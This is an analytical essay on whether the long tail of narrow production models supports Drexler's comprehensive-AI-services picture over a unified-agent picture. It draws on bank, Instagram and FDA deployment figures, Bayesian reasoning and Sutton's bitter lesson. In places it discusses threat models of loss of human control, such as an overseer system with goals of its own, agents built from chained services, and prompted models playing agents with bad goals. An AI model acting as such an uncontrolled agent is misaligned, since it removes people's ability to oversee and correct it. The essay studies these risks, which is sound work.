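# Whether the persistence of narrow AI models in production bears on frontier AI risk

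## Narrow models, general agents and the question at issue

Most of the machine learning that companies run every day consists of narrow production models, each trained for a single task such as scoring card payments for fraud, ranking advertisements, forecasting demand or spotting defective parts on a production line. Large language models are general models, which can handle a wide range of tasks without being retrained for each. Writers who worry about extreme harm from AI mostly have general models in mind, especially agents, which are AI systems that pursue a goal over many steps by choosing and taking actions, usually through software tools. Narrow models have remained in use as general models have improved. Some writers take this as a sign that advanced AI will arrive as a large collection of limited services, which would be easier to control. Others think it has no bearing on the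 danger.

### One bank, two systems

When a customer pays by card, a bank's fraud model might receive the amount, the merchant, the time and the customer's recent history. It estimates how likely the payment is to be fraudulent, and if the estimate passes a threshold, an investigator gets an alert. The banks that took part in the European Central Bank's *AI workshops with banks 2025* (2025), a series of meetings with its supervisors, described similar fraud models, which run in real time and raise alerts for expert investigators to follow up.

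Now suppose the same bank also sets up a general agent that runs on a large language model. The bank gives it logins for the payments software, customer records and email system, and tells it to reduce fraud losses. The agent can read case files, write to customers, freeze accounts, move the alert threshold or write new code, in whatever order it chooses.

These two systems differ in at least four ways, and arguments about AI risk often slide from one difference to another.

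One difference is range. The fraud model cannot answer an email, while the agent could work on fraud and then draft a loan contract without new training. Here, "narrow" and "general" refer only to this difference in range.

Another is whether the task has an end. Scoring a payment is a bounded task because it takes a fraction of a second and a fixed amount of computing. "Bring fraud losses down" is open-ended. There is always a bit more loss to remove, and more money, access and influence over the staff would all help to remove it. But a general system can have a bounded task too. If the bank had asked the agent to summarise forty closed cases by Friday, with permission only to read files, the agent would have been just as general and much less worrying.

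Systems also differ in whether they are passive, returning an output for someone else to use, or acting, changing things in the world themselves. This depends as much on how a model is installed as on the model itself. The banks told the ECB that credit models support human decisions on most loans, but that some small retail loans go through automatically. The same score can therefore inform a person's decision in one department and decide the loan in another, depending on the system's delegated authority, meaning what it may do without a person's approval.

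Frontier systems are the few most capable general models or agents at a given date, whether or not their developers have released them. All other systems are ordinary. Because the label depends on the date, a general agent that runs on a cheap older model is an ordinary system. Size has little to do with the distinction, since a very large model can still be narrow. Meta (2026) described an ad-ranking model whose serving system scales to around a trillion parameters (the adjustable numbers that a model learns in training), which puts it in the range of large language models. The model went live on Instagram in the last quarter of 2025, and the company credits it with 3% more ad conversions among targeted users.

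The four properties come apart in practice, as a few cases show:

| System | Range | Task | Effect on the world |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fraud score that feeds an alert queue | Narrow | Bounded | Passive |
| Credit score that approves small loans by itself | Narrow | Bounded | Acting |
| Self-driving car | Narrow | Bounded (one trip) | Acting |
| Trading program with orders to maximise profit | Narrow | Open-ended | Acting |
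| Language model that answers one question | General | Bounded | Passive |
| Agent with the bank's logins and orders to cut fraud losses | General | Open-ended | Acting |

Either of the last two rows could be ordinary or frontier, depending on the underlying model. People worry most about a unified agent, a single general system that plans and acts across many domains toward open-ended goals. A frontier unified agent is at the far end of all four scales, while the fraud score is at the near end. Most of the confusion comes from the cases in the middle, where "it's only a narrow model" or "it's only a tool" is true of one property but is assumed to cover the others too.

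### How many narrow models there are, and why they last

Meta's *Journey to 1000 models* (2025) reports that more than a thousand machine-learning models run on Instagram. They rank posts in the main feed, comments, notifications by importance, and the people a user might want to tag. A typical ranking model estimates the chance that a given person will like, comment on or follow something, and the software combines those estimates to set the order. An announcement for a talk at @Scale, an engineering conference, put the number of models at the start of 2023 on the order of ten. That earlier count covers only models that run on graphics processors, so the two may not be exactly comparable. Even so, the number grew perhaps a hundredfold in under two and a half years, while chatbots were becoming mass products.

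Meta's thousand models cover far fewer than a thousand tasks, though. The number includes experiments that serve a small share of the traffic, and each surface of the app has several stages of ranking, each with its own models. As a hypothetical example, ten surfaces with three stages each and thirty variants per stage would make 900 models. So the count reflects how much Meta experiments at least as much as how many different things it wants predicted.

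Banks are a better test of whether firms stick with older methods when newer ones are available. Between May and August 2025, the ECB held workshops with 13 banks, ten of which used AI for credit scoring and ten for fraud detection. None used generative AI, which produces text or images and includes large language models, for either task. They relied on techniques such as gradient boosting, which combines many small decision trees, each correcting the errors of those before it. *AI's impact on banking* (Singh, Schupbach and colleagues, 2025), the supervisors' own write-up, adds that banks used neural networks mainly for fraud detection. It also warns against generalising from so small a sample, and the banks reported on themselves. The ten credit-scoring banks make up about two thirds of the large supervised banks with such a system in production, so the small sample is less of a concern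 for credit scoring. For fraud detection, the share is about a quarter.

The unit in that case is the bank, whereas the Bank of England's *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2024), a survey it ran with the Financial Conduct Authority, counted use cases. Foundation models (large models that developers train on broad data and then adapt to many purposes) made up 17% of them. But a chatbot that three employees try out and a fraud system that screens every payment each count as one use case. The survey is also nearly two years old, and the Bank itself remarked on rapid adoption, so the share today could be a good deal higher.

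Medicine looks similar. The US Food and Drug Administration's list of AI-enabled devices had 1,614 entries in September 2026, up from 1,451 a year earlier. The Medical Futurist's *The Current State Of Over 1600 FDA-Approved, AI-Based Medical Devices* (2026) reports that none of them uses generative AI or a large language model. The absence of such devices reflects what the regulator has authorised as well as what developers have built. The list records authorisations, so a device on it may not be in use at any hospital. The FDA also cautions, as IntuitionLabs notes, that the list is "not a comprehensive resource".

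Revenue is the worst of these guides to how much narrow models are used. Fair Isaac, the company behind the FICO credit score, took $413.8 million from scores in the quarter to September 2026, up 33% on the year, according to Zacks' *FICO Q4 Earnings Beat on Scores, Pricing and Software Growth*. Revenue from mortgage scores rose 72% while the number of mortgages fell by a high single-digit percentage, so that growth came from higher prices rather than more use. If the fall was 8%, the average price per score rose by a factor of 1.72 / 0.92, or about 1.87.

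According to these figures, narrow models are in routine use in at least three large sectors, and their number is still rising on Instagram and on the FDA's list. The figures are not counts of predictions or decisions, so they don't measure what share of the work narrow models do. Such small-scope models are usually called, collectively, the long tail.

Companies keep narrow models in production for fairly mundane reasons. One is cost. Meta's engineers say that doubling the computing bill might be worth it for 1% more time spent in the app, but probably not for 0.05%. Another is speed. Instagram ranks in stages, using lightweight models to sift many candidates and heavier ones only on those that remain, because the heavier models are too slow to run on everything while a user waits. Banks mostly build their credit models in-house, partly to fit their own loans and data and partly for confidentiality.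 They gave development time, expense and trustworthiness as their reasons for leaving generative AI out of credit scoring. Validation is another reason. None of the 13 banks lets a model keep learning after deployment, so the model in use is the one reviewers tested. Cheaper general models would weaken some of these reasons, most obviously cost, but would do less about the need to show a supervisor how a loan decision was made.

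### The services picture

In *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019), the engineer Eric Drexler, then at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, turned observations of this kind into a theory of where AI is going. He begins with how people make AI systems and what they use them for. Research and development produces the systems, and they provide services, by which he means tasks performed for a client, either a person or another program. Earlier writers on superintelligence, such as Nick Bostrom in his 2014 book of that name, had tended to picture an advanced AI as a rational agent with goals of its own.

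The theory depends more on a service's limits than on its subject. In *Reframing Superintelligence*, a 2018 talk with the same title as the report, Drexler described AI systems as doing something that someone supposedly wants "in bounded time with bounded resources". His favourite example is translation. A translator does better work on a chemistry book if it knows chemistry, and it also benefits from knowing history and a good deal about human motives. A translation system could have all of that knowledge and outperform every human translator, and it would still be a function that takes in text and returns text. Drexler does not consider such a system an agent, despite its general knowledge and superhuman performance.

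A service in Drexler's sense can draw on very broad knowledge, and he writes explicitly of both narrow and broad services. The many fraud-scoring and ad-ranking models in production fit his picture, but so would a very capable general model that did bounded tasks on request. Because his picture depends on tasks being bounded, counting narrow models tests only part of it.

Drexler's account also includes agents. He concedes that nobody has a sharp definition of the word, but he is inclined to call a system an agent if it is best thought of as directed toward goals and if it plans and interacts with the world. Self-driving cars qualify, and he has no objection to them because people build them for a bounded purpose, as one class of service among many. For large strategic choices, he instead expects the people in charge to ask the software for good options and choose among them, since strategic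 decisions are slow enough to allow this and these people don't want to give up their power.

The boldest part of Drexler's proposal treats AI development as one more service. He argues that if progress in AI lets people automate and speed up every human task, it will also automate and speed up AI research, because the parts of that research people still do by hand are human tasks. AI technology would then improve AI technology without any single system having to rewrite itself. Some services interpret a request, others propose a design, and others build it, test it and monitor it in use. The result is a stable product that does its job and doesn't change until the next version. Drexler calls this arrangement comprehensive AI services. "Comprehensive" corresponds to "general" in "artificial general intelligence", or AGI, because the arrangement can produce a new service whenever someone needs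 one.

If that is right, there is less reason to build a unified agent, because the pool of services could already do whatever such an agent could do for its owner. Engineers can also test the services separately and check them against each other. Drexler concludes in one section title that AGI agents "offer no compelling value". He means this both as a description of how the field already works and as advice to keep it that way. Deployment figures can bear on the description, but the advice could be good even if the industry were ignoring it.

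Drexler acknowledges that this world could still be dangerous. The services could help bad actors, or supply products that people like but that harm them. Interacting services could also start to behave like an agent that no one designed, a possibility he leaves for further study. He thinks someone will probably build an AGI agent unless others actively prevent it, but hopes it would arrive only after defenders had very strong services. Critics reply that competition will push developers toward agents anyway.

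### Two positions and seven routes

One position is that a durable long tail supports the services picture and so lowers concern about unified agents. Scott Alexander gave an example of this reasoning in his 2019 Slate Star Codex review of Drexler's report. Google Translate and the Go program AlphaGo were two different AIs, and he saw no reason for anyone to write one system that did both. That example is weaker now because general language models can translate as one skill among hundreds. The bank and ad models have held up better, so the argument now has to rely on them.

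The argument has several steps. Firms still use narrow models although general ones are available, because specialisation has lasting advantages. Those advantages will persist as AI gets much more capable, so advanced AI will mostly take the form of bounded services. In such a world, unified agents will be rarer or easier to contain. A person could accept the early steps and reject any of the later ones. The last step also combines a claim about whether anyone builds a unified agent with a claim about how easily it can be contained once built. The second claim depends on how good the defensive services are, and the number of fraud models in banks is very weak evidence of that.

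The opposite position is that the long tail is irrelevant to catastrophic risk, the risk of very large and possibly irreversible harm such as mass casualties or a lasting loss of human control. On this view, the risk comes from a few frontier systems, and a million fraud-detection models don't change it. This is plausible as a claim about what could cause a catastrophe, but models that are harmless in themselves can still be evidence about where developers are heading, how fast, and who is paying.

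So whether the long tail matters depends on how it is supposed to matter. There are seven routes worth separating:

- Prediction: a world on its way to bounded services and a world on its way to unified agents may, or may not, differ in how many narrow models firms use today.
- Displacement: general methods that exploit growing computation may replace specialised models, as the computer scientist Richard Sutton's "bitter lesson" would suggest.
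- Orchestration: a general agent may call narrow models as tools, or build new ones, in which case their survival puts no limit on the agent.
- Commercial pressure: profits from narrow models may weaken the incentive to build general agents, or they may pay for the work.
- Diffusion: old models in use may show only how slowly firms take up a new technology after its invention.
- Concentration of risk: if a handful of frontier systems carry nearly all the catastrophic risk, the number of other models drops out of the estimate.
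- Interaction: many narrow models that act on one another may do serious harm with no general agent involved.

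## What the services picture predicts about narrow models

An observation supports a theory only if it was less likely under the rival theories. The main rival to Drexler's services picture is the unified-agent picture, in which the first AI system to outperform people at nearly everything is a unified agent. Neither side was mainly thinking about fraud scores and ad rankers, so we have to infer what each picture implies about them.

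### Description and advice in the 2019 report

In his 2019 report, Drexler bases his description of AI development on the systems of the time. Developers had built separate systems that translated languages, steered cars, recognised faces and beat Go masters, and they were automating parts of their own work, such as the search for good network designs. He extrapolates this pattern until services cover nearly every task at a superhuman level. He calls it fortunate that this description matches his safety advice, since developers will more readily adopt a safety strategy that fits what they are already doing.

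A long tail of narrow models fits the description of the present almost by definition. But the extrapolation needs support, so it matters whether Drexler's reasons for it imply that narrow models will last.

Drexler's services picture predicts that some narrow models will persist. He argued that specialisation has lasting advantages because many fields have little to do with each other. Separate systems can learn organic chemistry and financial management in parallel, and merging the daily work of the two would gain very little. He wrote that generality is "a challenge, not a default", and expected diminishing returns from stretching one system across all human knowledge. As evidence he cited a 2017 translation system in which a managing component sent pieces of each sentence to a few of several thousand small networks. During training, the small networks came to specialise in particular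 features of grammar and meaning without anyone assigning them.

That example helps him less than it seems to, because all of those networks sat inside one translation system and developers trained them together. Division of labour can evidently happen inside a single large model as well as between separate products, and some large language models now have the same design.

In his other argument, Drexler compares the range of possible tasks to a surface and services to the tiles that cover it. Narrow services are small tiles, broad services are large ones, and gaps are tasks that no service can do yet. Software matches each request to the nearest tile, and when a request falls into a gap, a service that builds services makes a new one. He thinks this makes it less urgent to widen any individual model, because coverage depends on the whole set. But the tiling idea doesn't fix the size of the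 tiles, since four enormous ones could cover the surface as well as ten thousand small ones. Drexler expects many small tiles because of his separate opinion about how hard generality would be, and that opinion could turn out to be wrong without much affecting the rest of his argument.

### Ngo's objections

The AI safety researcher Richard Ngo (2019) responded to Drexler in *Comments on CAIS* (short for comprehensive AI services) after several conversations with him. He concedes at the start that he is broadly sympathetic to the claim that AI services will be able to replace people in most cognitively difficult jobs well before anyone develops a single system that can do nearly all of them. Deep learning might keep succeeding wherever there is plenty of training data, without learning to reason in general ways. For example, a system could learn from court documents to imitate lawyers well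 enough to replace most of them without understanding law as they do.

His main objection is that powerful services are hard to make safe one by one, while weak services are hard to combine into something that can compete with a unified agent. In the bank example, a service that could run the whole fraud department would need to understand criminals, customers, software and the law, and testing it would be about as hard as testing a general agent. The bank could instead split the department into two hundred small scoring functions, each easy to test, but then someone or something would have to decide which to use and what to do about the results. Ngo suspects that an overseer system would end up with that job, and that it could be dangerous if it had goals of its own.

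Ngo also doubts that complex tasks split neatly. While writing his comments, he had to keep in mind an overall impression of Drexler's ideas, which drew on conversations, essays and a great deal of background knowledge, and which he revised as he wrote. He could not see how one service could do the understanding and pass it on to another that did the writing. He accepts that an advanced AI might well have modules, but he objects to requiring each one to have a role that people specified, or could even comprehend, because he expects such systems to lose to ones that learn their own internal divisions. He points out that if a "service" doesn't need a known task, each lobe of the human brain counts as one, and describing a brain that way doesn't make it less dangerous.

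Ngo's last argument about competitiveness starts from the observation that people use mostly the same mental abilities for most of what they do. If many AI services also need the same abilities, it would probably be cheaper to build those abilities once, in a single system that picks up new tasks quickly without retraining. Ngo says this would be the kind of general system that people were worried about in the first place, rather than a service.

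The argument from shared faculties bears most directly on the long tail, but it applies to some narrow models much more than others. A translator, a contract summariser and a customer-service assistant all need to understand language and know a fair amount about people. A fraud model needs to turn some facts about a payment into a probability in a fraction of a second, and broader abilities would not help. Ngo's argument therefore suggests that language tasks will merge into general systems while fraud scoring stays separate for a long time. That is roughly what happened. One language model can now translate, summarise and write code, while the banks in the ECB's workshops still relied on narrow models for fraud and credit scoring. Both facts are consistent with the views of critics of the services picture.

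### Shah's doubts and Drexler's reply

Rohin Shah, another AI safety researcher, uses an analogy in his summary of the 210-page report to explain why competition might favour narrow systems. Optimising a vehicle for speed produces a racing car, and optimising it for carrying passengers produces a bus, but neither is good at everything. Likewise, strong optimisation for a bounded task should remove whatever doesn't serve the task, including any tendency to make long-term plans.

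Shah was not convinced, because he thought deep learning had shown that training one network end to end, from raw input to final answer, usually beats dividing the job into parts by hand. This had already happened in computer vision and language processing, and he thought it was happening in robotics. He expected services to arrive first, because structured systems need less computing, but he expected a single integrated agent to outperform them at most tasks once someone could build one.

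Drexler replied by email that nobody can train a broad set of tasks "end to end", because such a set has many different inputs and outputs. He argued that organic synthesis, celestial mechanics and ancient Greek have few direct links between them, and that this is a fact about the subjects that would hold for any learner. Shah suspected that the links look sparse because human minds are limited, though he said he didn't know how to argue for this further. Shah also conceded that a structured system will cope better with situations unlike its training data, so he claimed an advantage for integrated systems only in performance at the task they were trained for.

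Two years later Shah restated his view more carefully. He argued that for any task, integrated models outperform assembled systems above some threshold of data, computing and model size, and that this threshold is higher for harder tasks. At any given time, assembled systems would therefore do the hardest jobs. As resources grew, integrated models would take over those jobs, and people would find even harder ones for the assembled systems.

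The long tail of narrow models is compatible with Shah's argument, which concerns large jobs, such as running a whole investigation, where the alternative to one integrated system is a set of components with boundaries that engineers chose. A fraud model that goes straight from the details of a payment to a probability is itself an end-to-end model, and it is narrow because its task is narrow. Banks would still have separate fraud models even if Shah were right about every large job.

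In the discussion under Shah's summary, Wei Dai, a computer scientist who writes on AI safety, asked why someone couldn't make a general agent by connecting a service that makes plans to one that carries them out, and giving both access to the internet. Shah answered that Drexler would not call this an AGI agent, since nobody had trained the whole assembly toward one long-term goal, and people could still inspect the plans. But he admitted that this didn't clearly solve any major problem, and that Drexler's arguments on the point weren't strong enough to convince everyone. If Dai was right, building an agent would take little extra work once services were widespread, so evidence for services would be only weak evidence against agents.

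### What Drexler changed his mind about in 2023

In July 2023, a few months after OpenAI released the language model GPT-4, Drexler reviewed his report section by section. He thought its abstract model fitted reality quite well, even though the technology had developed in a way he hadn't anticipated.

The most important change concerned specialisation. He had imagined specialised systems providing specialised services, but a single general technology was providing translation, summaries, conversation, medical answers, computer code and internet search. He did not take this as a refutation, because he thought generality made specialisation easier. Developers were adapting general models to particular jobs through extra training and prompts, and the adapted versions were cheaper, more reliable and better at those jobs.

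He still saw the world as one of AI services, but language models led him to think that general agents might be easier to build than he had expected. In the 2019 report he had argued that powerful unified agents would be more complex to build than services. He now wrote that language models undercut this argument significantly, though not decisively, since one system evidently could have very broad abilities. He still saw no persuasive argument that unified agents had greater value, but thought people would probably develop them anyway. The models' lack of goals of their own did not reassure him, because a prompt could get one to play the part of an agent with bad goals.

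These revisions weaken the link between the services picture and the long tail. In the 2019 version, the typical service was a specialised system, so a world of services would contain many narrow models. In the 2023 version, one general model could provide a bank with fifty bounded services, using a different prompt for each and no narrow models. Drexler would count that as a success for his picture, but the bank's fraud score would also count as one, so neither outcome gives the picture much support.

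Matthew Barnett (2023), in *Updating Drexler's CAIS model*, credited Drexler with correctly predicting that there would be millions of AIs and no huge system acting as one entity. A commenter objected that the millions were all copies of the same few models, with the same memories and largely the same values. The commenter wrote that the field could have developed as Drexler predicted, but "we have three big labs with three big foundation models." Barnett agreed that GPT-4's lack of modularity counted against Drexler, but answered that it was still a bounded service and didn't plot with its copies. He added that general models might still become specialised, since human workers divide up their labour despite having general abilities.

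Part of Barnett's answer is now out of date, because developers routinely run general models as agents over many steps. The comparison with human labour has held up better. But the argument was about frontier models, so counting fraud-scoring models could not have settled it.

### The later restatement and its critics

Drexler has since rebuilt the theory around orchestration, in which one system chooses, calls and combines others to complete a larger task. His *Orchestrating Intelligence* (2025) claims that generality is becoming a speciality. He expects large models to understand requests, track context and delegate, while smaller specialist models supply depth in each field. He admits there that in 2019 he "had no idea of the potential strength and generality of LLMs".

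He supports this with a calculation about training costs, which are roughly proportional to the number of parameters times the amount of training text. Developers do best when they increase the two together, so a model ten times larger costs about a hundred times as much. For the price of one model with 500 billion parameters, a developer could train 100 models with 50 billion each, or 10,000 with 5 billion each. The 10,000 small models would have 50 trillion parameters in total, a hundred times as many as the large one.

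By the same rule, however, each small model needs a hundredth as much text as the large one, so all 10,000 together need a hundred times as much. Unless someone finds that much specialist material, many of the small models will be trained on the same text and store the same things, which wastes the extra capacity. Drexler does recognise constraints other than computing. The people who know enough cardiology to train a cardiology model mostly work in hospitals and universities, and few of them know machine learning, so scaling up general models has been easier. He expects AI assistance to remove that obstacle.

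His evidence that orchestration is already widespread is thin. The essay's longest list of examples is a footnote that Anthropic's model Claude wrote for him from an automated research report, and he tells readers not to cite its contents as facts. *The shift from models to compound AI systems* (Zaharia, Khattab and colleagues, 2024) gives him firmer support, reporting that developers were increasingly getting the best results from systems with several components. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, similarly describes such systems as at least one AI model together with components that process data in ways the model did not learn. But those other components can be ordinary software, so a general model with a search engine or calculator attached is a compound system that contains no narrow model.

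The fullest later statement is Drexler's *Framework for a Hypercapable World*, an essay published on his AI Prospects site by January 2026. Its central claim is that intelligence is a resource, not an entity, and that people can apply it through the same structures that let organisations build spacecraft. Several models propose competing plans, people choose among them with advice from other models, specialised systems carry out bounded pieces of the chosen plan, and others monitor the results. Drexler says orchestration has become central to AI development and that his framework anticipated this. He also says the work "is not an exercise in prediction".

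Those two statements are hard to reconcile. If the framework anticipated orchestration, events should have been able to contradict it. If it only maps what people could choose to build, then neither orchestration nor a long tail of narrow models can confirm it. Owen Cotton-Barratt (2026) leans toward the second reading in his sympathetic guide, *How (and why) to read Drexler on AI*. He describes the work as neither quite a prediction nor quite a prescription, and says that Drexler is trying to make readers aware of the options. A summary of the guide on the Effective Altruism Forum lists questions that Drexler leaves underexplored, including when people might still want agents.

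Readers who commented on Cotton-Barratt's guide were harsher. Several found the *Framework* essay vague, and one suspected that an AI had written much of it. Drexler had disclosed that Claude drew the core ideas from his earlier articles and that he steered and edited the result. A participant in the 2019 discussion complained that Drexler ignores important questions that others raise. Cotton-Barratt thinks people who dismiss Drexler's work have usually misread it.

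One of the complaints has some substance. Drexler writes that optimisation means minimising the use of resources, and a commenter called this "flatly false", since a salesman wants to sell as many goods as possible. Drexler is writing about bounded tasks, where the claim is reasonable, because the best way to finish a job on time uses as few resources as possible. The salesman's task is unbounded, so the example doesn't refute Drexler's claim, but it raises the question of whether people will keep giving AI systems bounded tasks. We can't answer that by counting the narrow models in use.

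### The inference in numbers

The weight of a piece of evidence is its likelihood ratio, which is the probability of the evidence if one theory is true divided by its probability if the rival theory is true. By Bayes' rule, the odds on the first theory after seeing the evidence are the odds before seeing it multiplied by this ratio.

Suppose, for illustration, that someone starts out 40% confident in the services picture and 60% confident in the unified-agent picture. They put the chance that narrow models would still be in wide use today at 0.95 if the services picture is right and 0.85 if the unified-agent picture is right. The second figure is high because critics like Ngo and Shah also expected services to come first, and because a narrow fraud-scoring model is cheap and fast under either picture. The likelihood ratio is 0.95 / 0.85, or about 1.12. Multiplying the starting odds of 0.40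 / 0.60, or about 0.67, by this ratio gives about 0.745, so seeing narrow models still in wide use raises their confidence in the services picture from 40% to about 43%.

So the survival of narrow models raises this person's confidence in the services picture by only three percentage points, because they already thought survival was 89% likely (0.40 × 0.95 + 0.60 × 0.85). The disappearance of narrow models would have changed their confidence much more, from 40% to about 18%, because disappearance was one third as likely under the services picture (0.05) as under the other (0.15).

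The result depends on the two inputs, and people can reasonably disagree about them:

| Chance of a long tail today if the services picture is right | Chance if the unified-agent picture is right | Likelihood ratio | Confidence in services picture, starting from 40% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 0.85 | 1.12 | 43% |
| 0.80 | 0.85 | 0.94 | 39% |
| 0.95 | 0.50 | 1.90 | 56% |
| 0.95 | 0.20 | 4.75 | 76% |

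The row that starts with 0.80 is for readers who take Drexler's 2023 revision seriously. If general models can provide most services, a world of services might have somewhat fewer narrow models than the 2019 report implied, and their survival becomes very slight evidence against the services theory. All four rows also treat the two pictures as mutually exclusive and as the only possibilities. This makes the argument look stronger than it is, because Drexler came to expect both services and general agents. A third theory, in which both exist, would predict a long tail of narrow models about as well as the other two do.

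One way for a defender of the services picture to get a bigger ratio is to argue that the unified-agent picture predicted the decline of narrow models, which would lower its 0.85. Someone who believes that shared faculties make it efficient to merge services, and that integrated systems beat structured ones given enough computing, should perhaps have expected more merging by now. But neither Ngo nor Shah gave a date, and neither argument applies well to fraud scoring. Lowering the figure to 0.50 would require a critic who had committed to more than these two did.

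Evidence from a second or third sector adds much less than evidence from the first, whichever picture is right, because banking, advertising and medicine are not independent. Cost, speed and the need for validation keep narrow models in place in more than one of them, so anyone who has learned about the banks should already expect much the same elsewhere. By contrast, ten independent observations with a likelihood ratio of 1.12 each would have a combined ratio of about 3, enough to raise a probability from 40% to 67%.

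The most promising approach is to look for an observation that better distinguishes the services picture from its rival. Suppose that firms tested a general model against a narrow one on the same task, with similar costs and the same validation, and kept choosing the narrow one even for work that involves language. If that had a 0.60 chance under the services picture and a 0.20 chance under its rival, the likelihood ratio would be 3, and this finding alone would raise the probability of the services picture from 40% to 67%. The ECB's banks don't provide this evidence, because expense was one of their reasons for leaving generative AI out of credit scoring. Facts about what firms allow general agents to do may have larger ratios.

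A defender who returns to the 2019 version, with its specialised systems for specialised services, gets a firmer prediction of a long tail of narrow models. But that version fits less well with the fact that a single general model now handles translation, summarising and coding. Suppose this merger had a 0.20 chance under the 2019 version and a 0.60 chance under the unified-agent picture, a likelihood ratio of one third. Combined with the ratio of 1.12 from the surviving narrow models, this lowers the starting 40% to about 20%.

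## The bitter lesson as a forecast that specialised models will be displaced

People often cite the "bitter lesson" to explain why translation, summarising and coding merged into single language models. If the same reasoning applied to fraud scores and ad rankers, today's many specialised models would be temporary and a poor guide to the form of advanced AI. The phrase comes from an essay by Richard Sutton, a founder of reinforcement learning, whose argument is narrower than the forecast that specialised models will be displaced.

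### What the essay argues

Sutton (2019), in *The Bitter Lesson*, looked back over 70 years of AI research and concluded that general methods that exploit computation are ultimately the most effective, by a large margin. His reason is that computing keeps getting cheaper. If computing per dollar doubles every 18 months, the rate Sutton used in a 2026 podcast, Sequoia Capital's *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed*, it grows fourfold over a three-year project and about a hundredfold over ten years. A program that searches or learns can use all of the extra computing, while one that relies on expert rules gains little from it. Researchers tend to plan as if their computing power will stay constant, in which case building in human knowledge of a subject would be one of the few ways to improve a program.

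Sutton gives four main cases. In 1997 a machine beat the world chess champion, Garry Kasparov, by searching very deeply through possible moves, which dismayed the many researchers who had tried to build in human understanding of chess. Go followed the same course about twenty years later, though its programs also learned to judge positions by playing against themselves. In a 1970s speech recognition competition sponsored by DARPA, the US defence research agency, systems with built-in knowledge of words, speech sounds and the vocal tract lost to statistical models that did much more computing. In computer vision, researchers once wrote programs that looked for edges and simple shapes, but neural networks that learn their own features now perform much better.

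Sutton sees a pattern in these cases. Researchers build their knowledge into a system, which helps at first and is satisfying, but progress then levels off and the breakthrough comes from an approach that scales with computing power. Two methods seem to him to scale without limit: search, which tries out many possibilities, and learning, which adjusts the system in response to data or experience.

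Sutton chose the cases himself and didn't look for ones where built-in knowledge kept its advantage. He also mentions that vision networks still have a little built-in knowledge, such as the assumption that an object looks much the same wherever it appears in a picture. Still, four fields over several decades is a fair amount of evidence, and the mechanism he proposes would explain all four.

### General methods and general models

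Readers tend to draw three claims from the essay:

- General methods beat hand-built knowledge.
- One general model beats many trained specialists.
- Specialists will leave production.

Sutton argues only that general methods beat hand-built knowledge. The winner in each of his cases was a specialised system. The machine that beat Kasparov played only chess, and the statistical speech recognisers of the 1970s handled only speech. His evidence compares narrow systems that differed in how they got their skill.

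| | Narrow range | General range |
|---|---|---|
| **Mostly hand-built knowledge** | Chess programs that copied expert judgement | Cyc, a store of common-sense facts that people have been writing by hand since 1984 |
| **Mostly general methods** | AlphaZero's chess player, a fraud score | Large language models |

The bitter lesson predicts that systems built on hand-written knowledge will give way to systems that learn. The claim that general models will displace specialised ones needs a separate argument. For example, a specialised fraud model that uses gradient boosting already learns its rules from past payments, although bank staff usually choose many of its inputs.

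DeepMind's AlphaZero shows the difference most clearly. Given little more than the rules of a game and a lot of computing, it learned by playing against itself and surpassed every human player. It also beat AlphaGo, an earlier DeepMind program that had learned partly from human games. Sutton says he felt vindicated by such a pure case of the lesson. Yet the method produced a separate player for each game. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel raised this point, which he credited to the philosopher Toby Ord, in *Richard Sutton*, an interview from September 2025. Sutton replied that the idea is totally general and that the developers hadn't set out to make one agent for all the games. His research ambition is an agent that treats chess and Atari as different situations in one world, but AlphaZero's success doesn't show that such an agent would play better chess than a chess specialist.

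AlphaFold, DeepMind's system for predicting a protein's three-dimensional shape from its sequence of amino acids, is a more mixed case. The 2021 version learned from known protein structures, but its designers also built in some geometry, such as the fact that the distances between any three points must form a triangle. The 2024 version dropped some of this built-in geometry, relied more on generic learning and handled more kinds of molecule. The bitter lesson did apply to AlphaFold, but it produced a better specialised model.

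Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, two computer scientists who expect AI to spread as slowly as earlier technologies did, make a related objection in *AI as Normal Technology*, an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute. They accept the lesson as an observation about methods, but think people misread it when they apply it to building products, where it "has never been even close to true". Their example is the recommender systems on social media. Their models have become more general, but companies still write the business rules, the user interface and other components by hand. This code can add up to around a million lines.

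This is a good reply to anyone who thinks that a strong enough model makes engineering unnecessary. It is a weaker reason to expect specialised models to survive, because Instagram could replace its thousand models with one and still need the million lines of code. That code does give narrow models some protection, since engineers wrote it to work with the existing models and would have to rewrite and retest parts of it to replace them. If AI systems make code easier to write, that protection will shrink.

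### Sutton on language models

Sutton has since become a critic of large language models, so his lesson is an awkward basis for predicting that they will displace everything else. He told Patel that they clearly use massive computation, but also put in a great deal of human knowledge, because they learn from text that people wrote. He expects systems that learn from their own experience to overtake them, which would be another instance of the bitter lesson. He was more cautious at MIT in May 2026, where, according to The Tech's *Richard Sutton talks vision for superintelligence in Dertouzos Lecture on May 13* (2026), he said we would have to see whether an opposing approach eventually supersedes them.

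Rogers (2026), in *The human knowledge loophole in the 'bitter lesson' for LLMs*, distinguishes two readings of the essay. The "hard" reading is that scale is all you need, and the "soft" reading is that approaches relying on human knowledge have historically lost to approaches relying on computation. Language models fit the hard reading well, but it is unclear how they fit the soft one, since they rely heavily on both human knowledge and computation.

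Sutton also rejects some views people attribute to him. He told Sequoia Capital's interviewers that the lesson doesn't rule out "fancy algorithms", as long as they scale with computation, and that built-in knowledge and learning need not conflict in principle, though they have in practice. He told Patel that the lesson is an empirical observation about 70 years of history and need not apply to the next 70.

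Sutton's current theory gives specialisation a new role. He and his former student Khurram Javed hold what they call the big world hypothesis, that the world is vastly more complex than any agent, so no agent can learn everything in advance and each has to keep learning about the part of the world it is in. If he is right, two copies of one general agent, one working in a bank and the other in a hospital, would gradually come to know different things and end up as something like specialists. In July 2026 Sutton and Javed left the AI company Keen Technologies to found Oak Lab, which, according to BetaKit's *AI pioneer Richard Sutton founds new research lab*, will build agents that learn while in use. Sutton therefore has a commercial interest in today's language models being a dead end, although he held that view before he had the company.

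### General models against specialists

The claim that general models beat specialised ones already affects which projects get funded. In Marginal Revolution's *General-purpose large language models outperform specialized clinical AI tools on medical benchmarks* (2026), the economist Tyler Cowen wrote that the result in the title didn't surprise him, and that the broader point is a big reason why his grant programme, Emergent Ventures, quickly rejects a fairly large number of proposals.

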